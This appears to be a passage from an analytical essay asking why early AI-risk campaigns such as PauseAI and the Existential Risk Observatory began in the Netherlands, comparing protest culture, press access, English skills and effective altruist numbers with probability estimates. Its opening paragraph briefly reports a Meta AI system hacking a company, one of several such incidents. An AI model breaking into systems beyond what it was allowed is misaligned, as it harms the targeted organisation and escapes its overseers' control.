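The petition by WeMove Europe comes closest to PauseAI's position. It appeared in August 2026, after a Meta AI system had hacked a company, which WeMove Europe counted as the third such incident in a few weeks. Besides a temporary pause, WeMove Europe asked the EU to make companies prove that their most powerful systems were safe by design before building or releasing them, and to hold the companies legally liable for harm. Like PauseAI, it called for an international supervisory body, but it also demanded that AI serve ecological and social goals instead of investors' profits. The petition is a European campaign with a Dutch version, so it is weak evidence about the Netherlands in particular.

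The ZZD-coalitie (Zorgvuldig en Zorgzaam Digitaal, "careful and caring digital") is a Dutch campaign. In 2025, more than 700 citizens and academic experts joined its appeal for transparency, public AI infrastructure and councils in which citizens could take part in decisions. In 2026 it complained that State Secretary Willemijn Aerdts had ignored them, and that Microsoft's data centre in the Sloterdijk area of Amsterdam had not been debated democratically. The coalition questions whether more AI is desirable at all, and for whom, rather than calling for a pause until AI is safe.

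In early November activists entered the site of a Microsoft data centre under construction in Amsterdam. One group was protesting against the social and environmental damage of the AI boom, and the other against Microsoft's services to the Israeli army and to ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency (Haász, 2026, *Aktivisták hatoltak be a Microsoft épülő adatközpontjának területére Amszterdamban*). The occupation was part of a weekend of action across Europe, and the groups involved shared one demand, a moratorium on large new data centres (Turki, 2026, *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm*).

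Such a moratorium would overlap with PauseAI's aims in practice, since companies need data centres to train and run advanced models. The overlap is probably accidental. People who oppose a data centre because of its electricity use or its customers would still oppose it even if they thought the AI inside it was harmless. Stopping one building in Amsterdam might also do little to bring about a pause if Microsoft could put the computers somewhere else.

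None of these three campaigns has a documented tie to Dutch effective altruist or rationalist groups, and their concerns about capitalism, ecology and democracy come from other traditions. PauseAI and ERO have such ties, at least through shared events and donors.

Their support is difficult to compare with PauseAI's. The ZZD-coalitie's 700 supporters are 28 times the number who came to PauseAI's Amsterdam protest, but signing a letter takes much less time than attending a protest. The 2023 petition, with almost 600 signatories, is a closer match, and by that measure the two sides are about equal. There is no headcount for the building site, so it is unclear whether more people turned out against Microsoft than for a pause. The occupiers took a greater personal risk, since entering a building site can lead to arrest.

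Turnout at two British protests can be roughly compared. Mills reported that the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug brought hundreds of people to Downing Street on 5 December 2026, two weeks after PauseAI UK drew 1,000. The protesters demanded state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres, and some carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us". British campaigners concerned with AI's present harms had already marched with those concerned with its future harms that February. In the Netherlands, by contrast, Bits of Freedom and Waag Futurelab had refused to sign the 2023 petition.

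These other campaigns make the Dutch scene look broader but no more exceptional, since people in other countries were protesting about the same things that autumn. The Dutch were clearly ahead only in founding ERO and PauseAI early.

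## Does political culture, media access or chance explain the Dutch case?

Chance explains the early Dutch start at least as well as anything particular to the Netherlands. The country has open politics, excellent English and a large effective altruist movement, but its neighbours share many of these advantages, and the movement became large only after the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) began. Contacts in publishing and politics probably helped the campaigners get into the newspapers, but those contacts do not explain why they started campaigning.

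"Chance" here means that Otto Barten and Joep Meindertsma acted for reasons that had little to do with where they lived, so people like them could as easily have started in Copenhagen or Zurich.

Denmark, Sweden, Belgium, Switzerland and Germany are good comparisons because they are also rich democracies in the same part of Europe. None of them has a known AI-risk campaign as old as ERO or PauseAI, although a small group with a website only in Danish would be easy to miss. A trait that all six countries share, such as good English, may have made a campaign more likely, but it cannot on its own explain why the Netherlands had one first.

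In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), recorded around the end of 2023, Meindertsma mentioned PauseAI protests in Germany, Denmark and Belgium as well as the Netherlands. He thought the largest anywhere had drawn about 20 people. People in these countries were open to protesting once somebody else had started.

### Political culture

In the University of Amsterdam's *Trust in the street* (2025), the sociologist Jan Willem Duyvendak mentions the Netherlands' lack of an electoral threshold, its many advisory councils and a political culture that takes citizens seriously. Amsterdam's mayor has repeatedly said that everyone has the right to protest, and Dutch protests rarely escalate. People with unusual worries might reasonably expect a hearing there. If this openness explains why the campaigns began in the Netherlands, the Dutch should protest more than their neighbours,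 and the campaigners would probably have mentioned it.

The Netherlands has many demonstrations, but few Dutch people go to them. Amnesty International's *Opinieonderzoek demonstratievrijheid* (2022) reports that The Hague had 350 demonstrations a year at the start of the century and 1,874 in 2021, or about five a day. *Report on changing patterns of citizens' political participation* (Pamies, Morales and colleagues, 2024) places the Netherlands in the group of countries with the lowest participation, based on twenty years of European Social Survey data on whether people had demonstrated in the past twelve months. *Mapping Out The Protest Gap* (Schat, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, reports a similar result for young people from a 2024 Eurobarometer survey. Only 9% of Dutch respondents aged 16 to 30 had ever been to a street protest, the lowest share in the European Union,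 where the average was 16%.

| Country | Adults who demonstrated in the past year, 2002–2022 (Pamies and colleagues) | Aged 16–30, ever demonstrated (Schat) | Aged 16–30, created or signed a petition (Schat) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | under 10% | 9% | 35% |
| Denmark | similar to the Netherlands | 16% | 43% |
| Sweden | around 10% | 11% | 22% |
| Belgium | around 10% | 12% | 20% |
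| Germany | around 10% | 17% | 24% |
| Switzerland | around 10% | not in the survey | not in the survey |

A country can have many demonstrations but few demonstrators if most of the events are tiny, as PauseAI's were. Still, judging by these figures, Germany would have been a better place for a protest movement than the Netherlands, as would France, where more than a fifth of adults demonstrate in a typical year.

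Signing petitions is too common in the region to explain why the Netherlands was first. The Dutch are keen on petitions, which fits the success of the one that campaigners took to parliament in June 2023, but young Danes sign even more of them. Among adults, Pamies and colleagues placed the Netherlands in the same high group as Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Sweden, with Denmark close to that group.

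Schat examined which young people were missing from Dutch protests and found that those who felt they understood their government well were less likely to have protested than similar people in Germany and Denmark. Perhaps they prefer other ways of influencing politics. That would fit Meindertsma, who has spent much more time writing to and meeting politicians and journalists than protesting. But the result is weak because Schat used a significance level of 0.2, at which about one in five tests would find an effect where none exists. She could not explain most of the gap between the countries.

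Duyvendak also argues that demonstrating is a sign of trust in democracy, because people do it only if they believe they can make a difference. Pamies and colleagues found that in most countries, trust in political institutions had, on average, no association with protest, petitions and similar activities. Both may be right, since a person can distrust the government and still believe in democracy. If so, high trust in government does little to explain a campaign. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), an average of 40% of people in the countries surveyed trusted their national government. Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* puts the figure at 62% for Switzerland, where no early AI-risk campaign is known.

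The Netherlands has recent experience of mass civil disobedience. Extinction Rebellion repeatedly blocked the A12 motorway in The Hague to demand an end to fossil fuel subsidies. Resilience reported that after two years of escalation, the blockades became daily in September and October 2023, with up to 25,000 people on the biggest day and as many as 2,500 arrests in a single day. The subsidies became an important topic in national politics.

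The A12 climate blockades came too late to explain ERO, and their daily phase began four months after PauseAI did. The earlier blockades may have encouraged Meindertsma, but he did not copy their methods, and PauseAI's Amsterdam protest in 2025 drew about a thousandth of the A12's biggest crowd. More than 70 civil society organisations joined an A12 protest in solidarity after police had arrested eight climate activists, according to CIVICUS Lens' *The Netherlands*, whereas established digital-rights groups would not sign the AI petition. The Dutch protest movement was large and well connected, but it did little to strengthen the campaign on AI.

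The official welcome for protesters is also less secure than Duyvendak's description might suggest. An activist interviewed by CIVICUS Lens thought the government was criminalising climate protest while prosecutors left farmers alone, though some farmers' protests had been quite violent. In 2026 a committee of human rights lawyers asked the new cabinet not to judge protests by the occasional incident. VU Amsterdam cited research showing that 97% of protests pose no risk to public order and safety.

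Parliament is a more promising explanation because small parties can win seats more easily in the Netherlands than in most of its neighbours. A Dutch party needs enough votes for one of 150 seats, about 0.67% of the vote. Germany requires 5%, Sweden 4% and Denmark 2%, though Switzerland also has no national threshold. Volt, the party of Laurens Dassen, who wants to ban AI that is too risky, would have no seats under the German rule. But a sympathetic member of parliament can help a campaign only once it exists, and neither Barten nor Meindertsma started a party. The Dutch government also consults organised interests through advisory councils, but governments in all five comparison countries routinely consult such interests too, and these arrangements favour organisations that already have members and a reputation.

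The campaigners give other reasons. The Existential Risk Observatory cited its personal network. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that protests work by getting journalists and social media users to discuss a subject, a reason that applies in any country with a free press. The closest link between either founder and Dutch political culture is Meindertsma's earlier work on software for democratic participation. It shows he cared about involving citizens, but people build such tools in many countries.

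### Access to the press

A small country has few national newspapers, so one person with the right contacts may be able to reach most of the important editors. If this is how the Dutch campaigns got started, their founders should have had such contacts from the beginning, and should have found it easier to get coverage of AI risk than campaigners elsewhere.

There is some evidence for the contacts. ERO's first secretary worked in publishing, and the public faces of the 2023 petition had worked in national politics. A student group would have struggled to recruit such people.

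However, ERO was still advertising for a well-connected press officer three months after it began, and newspapers rejected some of its articles. Both are normal for an unknown organisation. A small national press can even be a disadvantage, because there are fewer other papers to try after a rejection.

Dutch AI safety groups did not think they had easy access to the media. In 2023 they told HenningB and Herbert that a media taboo on catastrophic risk was one of their problems. The complaint is a little surprising after a year of headlines about ChatGPT and extinction. HenningB and Herbert did not report who made it or how many agreed, and it may have come from students who had never pitched an article. But it is hard to reconcile with a press that was unusually open to the subject.

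Data on the structure of the press do little to explain the Dutch case. In the Worlds of Journalism Study's *Country Report* on the Netherlands, 40.7% of the journalists surveyed worked mainly for national or international media and 56.6% for local or regional ones. Private and public media each accounted for 44.6%. These figures do not measure how readily journalists accept an article from an outsider. Denmark and Sweden have small national presses too, and Belgium's is divided between two languages, so a Danish, Swedish or Flemish campaigner would have had about as few editors to persuade.

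The coverage that made PauseAI known abroad did not depend on the Dutch press, and a campaigner from any country could have sought it in the same way. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that he got the first article by contacting a journalist in Brussels. He explained that PauseAI would protest where OpenAI's Sam Altman was due to speak, and said it would probably be the first protest against AI in the world. The journalist talked with the protesters for half an hour, and Politico published the story.

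Duyvendak's account of how protests get attention explains PauseAI's early press coverage well. He says a protest makes the news if it is very large, uses radical tactics or does something new. PauseAI was neither large nor radical, so it appealed to journalists because it was new. That appeal faded, and Meindertsma found that journalists covered the first protests well and later ones hardly at all. PauseAI got the early attention because it was first, and a Danish or Belgian group could have had the same by starting a few months sooner.

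### English, Brussels and ASML

Good English was probably an advantage. Nearly everything effective altruists and rationalists wrote about AI was in English, and PauseAI recruited on an international chat server, which it could hardly have done in Dutch. The language company EF Education First ranked the Netherlands first in its 2020 index of English as a second language, published the year before ERO began.

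Denmark came second, Sweden fourth, Germany eighth, Belgium ninth and Switzerland eighteenth. The index is rough because people choose whether to take the company's test, and the gap between the top few countries would make little difference to somebody reading Nick Bostrom. Proficiency in English may help to explain why an early campaign was more likely in the Netherlands than in Spain or Italy, but it cannot explain why Denmark and Sweden did not have one.

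Brussels, a few hours from Utrecht by train, was a good place for PauseAI's first public action. The EU was negotiating its AI Act there, the technology companies had lobbying offices, and international reporters were already in the city. But if being near Brussels were enough to produce a campaign, somebody who lived there would probably have organised the protest. Besides, London and San Francisco had already had protests.

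ASML is the one advantage unique to the Netherlands. On its page about the Amsterdam protest of December 2025, PauseAI answered the question "Why the Netherlands?" by citing the company's monopoly, and added that ASML had even installed a way to shut its machines down remotely.

But this reason appeared too late to explain the founding. ERO's announcement did not mention ASML. Meindertsma brought it up with Clearer Thinking only when Spencer Greenberg asked how a pause could be enforced against people who ignored it. He proposed tracking chip sales through a supply chain that depends on a Taiwanese manufacturer and a Dutch supplier. He did not claim that this was why he had started a campaign in Utrecht. ASML became a good target for PauseAI only two and a half years after PauseAI was founded.

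### The size of the effective altruist movement

The Netherlands has a lot of effective altruists for its size. In a worldwide survey in 2024, 5.8% of respondents lived there and 7.0% lived in Germany, which has more than four times as many people. The Dutch rate per head was nearly four times the German rate and even higher than the British one. The comments on *Number of EAs per capita by country* list 61 people from the Netherlands and 95 from Germany at the movement's main London conference that year, or about 3.4 and 1.1 per million inhabitants.

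These figures date from after the campaigns had begun and EA Netherlands (EAN) had set up its student groups, so the earlier surveys are more relevant. The Netherlands was not among the five countries with the most respondents per head in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* (New Zealand, Norway, Australia, Britain and Switzerland). It was also not among the five with the most respondents overall in its *EA Survey 2020*. Canada, the fifth, had 4% of respondents, so the Dutch share just before ERO began was about 4% at most.

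The number of effective altruists per head was probably not decisive, because Switzerland and Norway have more than the Netherlands and neither had a known early campaign. The link between members and campaigns looks weak in the Netherlands too, since neither founder has a documented history in a Dutch group. Dutch effective altruists were also not especially worried about the far future. In 2024, they gave slightly less priority than British effective altruists to a set of causes that included AI and other existential risks, relative to global health and mental health.

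National differences in membership often depend on a few people. Estonia had by far the most effective altruists per head in the 2022 survey. When others asked its organisers what they had done right, one replied that they did not know either. Another said that Estonia was a small country that had been lucky to get a few active organisers early, who then persuaded members to fill in the survey. The organisers' courses and events were fairly standard. Some commenters suspected that Jaan Tallinn's wealth had helped, but one pointed out that he was not known to have given much to Estonian groups directly.

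Large movements elsewhere also had reasons not to campaign. Many effective altruists preferred to work quietly with companies and officials. *Possible mistake EAs are making*, a post on the EA Forum, links this reluctance to effective altruists' habit of looking for the single most useful thing they can do and concentrating on it. Voting and protesting do not suit this approach because nobody can do much more than their own share, and even a talented researcher adds only one person to a march. The post describes their long-standing scepticism of lobbying as unsurprising, since lobbying looked less effective ten years earlier.

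A country could therefore have hundreds of people who feared AI and still have no public campaign. Starting one took somebody who shared the fear but would ignore the usual advice on how to act on it. Barten and Meindertsma may have found that advice easier to ignore because they had not built their careers inside the movement.

### How likely was it by chance?

Suppose that 3% of the world's potential founders of AI-risk campaigns live in the Netherlands, and that ten campaigns begin independently. The probability that none of them is Dutch is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so the probability that at least one is Dutch is about 26%.

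Finding the probability of at least two Dutch campaigns also requires subtracting the probability of exactly one. That probability is 10 × 0.03 × 0.97^9, or about 23%, because any of the ten campaigns could be the Dutch one. This leaves 3.5% for two or more.

Better inputs are available, though none is certain. Seven campaign groups are known from 2014 to early 2026, and using ten would allow for a few missing from the list. For the Dutch share, the surveys suggest at most about 4% in 2020 and 5.8% in 2024. Membership may be the wrong measure, since neither founder is known to have belonged to the movement. By population, the Dutch share is about 2% of the EU and the rich English-speaking countries combined.

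| Dutch share | Basis | Number of groups | At least one Dutch | At least two Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | population | 7 | 13% | 0.8% |
| 2% | population | 10 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 4% | upper limit in 2020 | 7 | 25% | 2.9% |
| 4% | upper limit in 2020 | 10 | 34% | 5.8% |
| 5.8% | 2024 survey | 7 | 34% | 5.8% |
| 5.8% | 2024 survey | 10 | 45% | 11% |

One Dutch group would need no special explanation, but two are more surprising. With a 4% Dutch share, the probability of finding two among seven groups by chance is about 3%.

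The same arithmetic weakens the comparison with other countries. Germany had 7% of respondents in 2020, but with only seven groups in the world, the chance that none was German would be 60%. Sweden had 1.4% in 2019, and its chance of having none would be about 91%. With so few groups, most countries will have none, however well suited they are to campaigning. The lack of an early Danish or Swiss group is therefore only modest evidence against the idea that English or an open political system is an advantage.

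The probability that chance was responsible can't be inferred from the 2.9% alone, because it also depends on how well other explanations predict the result. If some Dutch advantage had tripled the share from 4% to 12%, the probability of at least two Dutch groups out of seven would be about 20%, seven times as high. This would be fairly good evidence for an advantage if somebody had named the Netherlands beforehand.

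### Noticing the Netherlands first

Nobody singled out the Netherlands beforehand. People noticed two Dutch campaigns and then asked what was special about the country. If both had begun in Norway, people would have asked the same question about Norway, and would probably have found an explanation in its politics or press.

So it makes more sense to ask how often any small country would stand out like this. Suppose ten countries each have 3% of the potential founders, and the other 70% live elsewhere. If ten campaigns begin at random, the probability that at least one of the ten countries gets two or more is about 31%, compared with 3.5% for a single country chosen in advance. This is only a rough guide because the real shares were less even. But the example is fairly realistic, since Rethink Priorities found in 2020 that 31% of effective altruists lived outside the five countries with the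 most effective altruists, close to the 30% assumed here.

The result also depends on which groups are counted. ERO and PauseAI, both Dutch, are two of the three oldest groups on the list. If each group had a 4% chance of being Dutch, the probability of that would be only about 0.5%, which sounds much more impressive than two out of seven. But the only reason to stop at three is that the fourth group was Australian, and PauseAI may have preceded it by only weeks.

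Small countries are also more likely than large ones to rank at the top or bottom of any per-capita list. One commenter on *Number of EAs per capita by country* recalled an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The American counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer and those with the highest are both mostly rural, because their populations are so small that a few cases change the rate a lot. Someone who saw only the low rates could easily think of other reasons for them. Similarly, one more or one fewer founder would move the Netherlands far up or down a ranking of campaigns per million people.

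### Two groups in one small scene

The calculations so far treat the founding of ERO and the founding of PauseAI as independent events, which they may not have been, given the personal links between the two organisations. If ERO encouraged Meindertsma, or just gave him people to talk to, it made the founding of PauseAI more likely.

Assuming a 4% share and seven independent groups, a country with one group has about a 12% chance of having another. If contact between campaigners doubled that to 24%, the probability of two Dutch groups would rise from 2.9% to about 6%. In the extreme case where PauseAI would not have existed without ERO, only ERO's founding has to be explained by chance, so the relevant probability is the 25% chance of at least one Dutch group.

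Barten's place on the board shows that he and Meindertsma worked together after PauseAI began, but there is no evidence that he persuaded Meindertsma to start it. Meindertsma says he started because GPT-4 frightened him, but GPT-4 came out everywhere at once, so its release does not explain why PauseAI began in the Netherlands. Dozens of programmers in Europe may have been close to starting something in the spring of 2023. If so, it mattered a good deal who could afford to put their job on hold.

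Later events also help distinguish chance from a lasting advantage. Dutch politics, newspapers and language changed little after 2023, so any advantage they gave this kind of campaign should have continued, whereas other countries should have caught up if the early start was mostly luck. By the end of 2026, London and Stockholm had both held far larger protests than any known in the Netherlands. The effective altruist movement explains the Dutch case even less well, since it grew several times over in the Netherlands in 2022 but the known protests stayed small.

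The test is imperfect because PauseAI was international from the start. Its Dutch founder may have put effort into London and Brussels that a more local campaigner would have put into The Hague. ERO also soon began writing for American readers. Dutch campaigners' good English would have made this easier, and it may have helped them found campaigns while drawing those campaigns away from the Netherlands.
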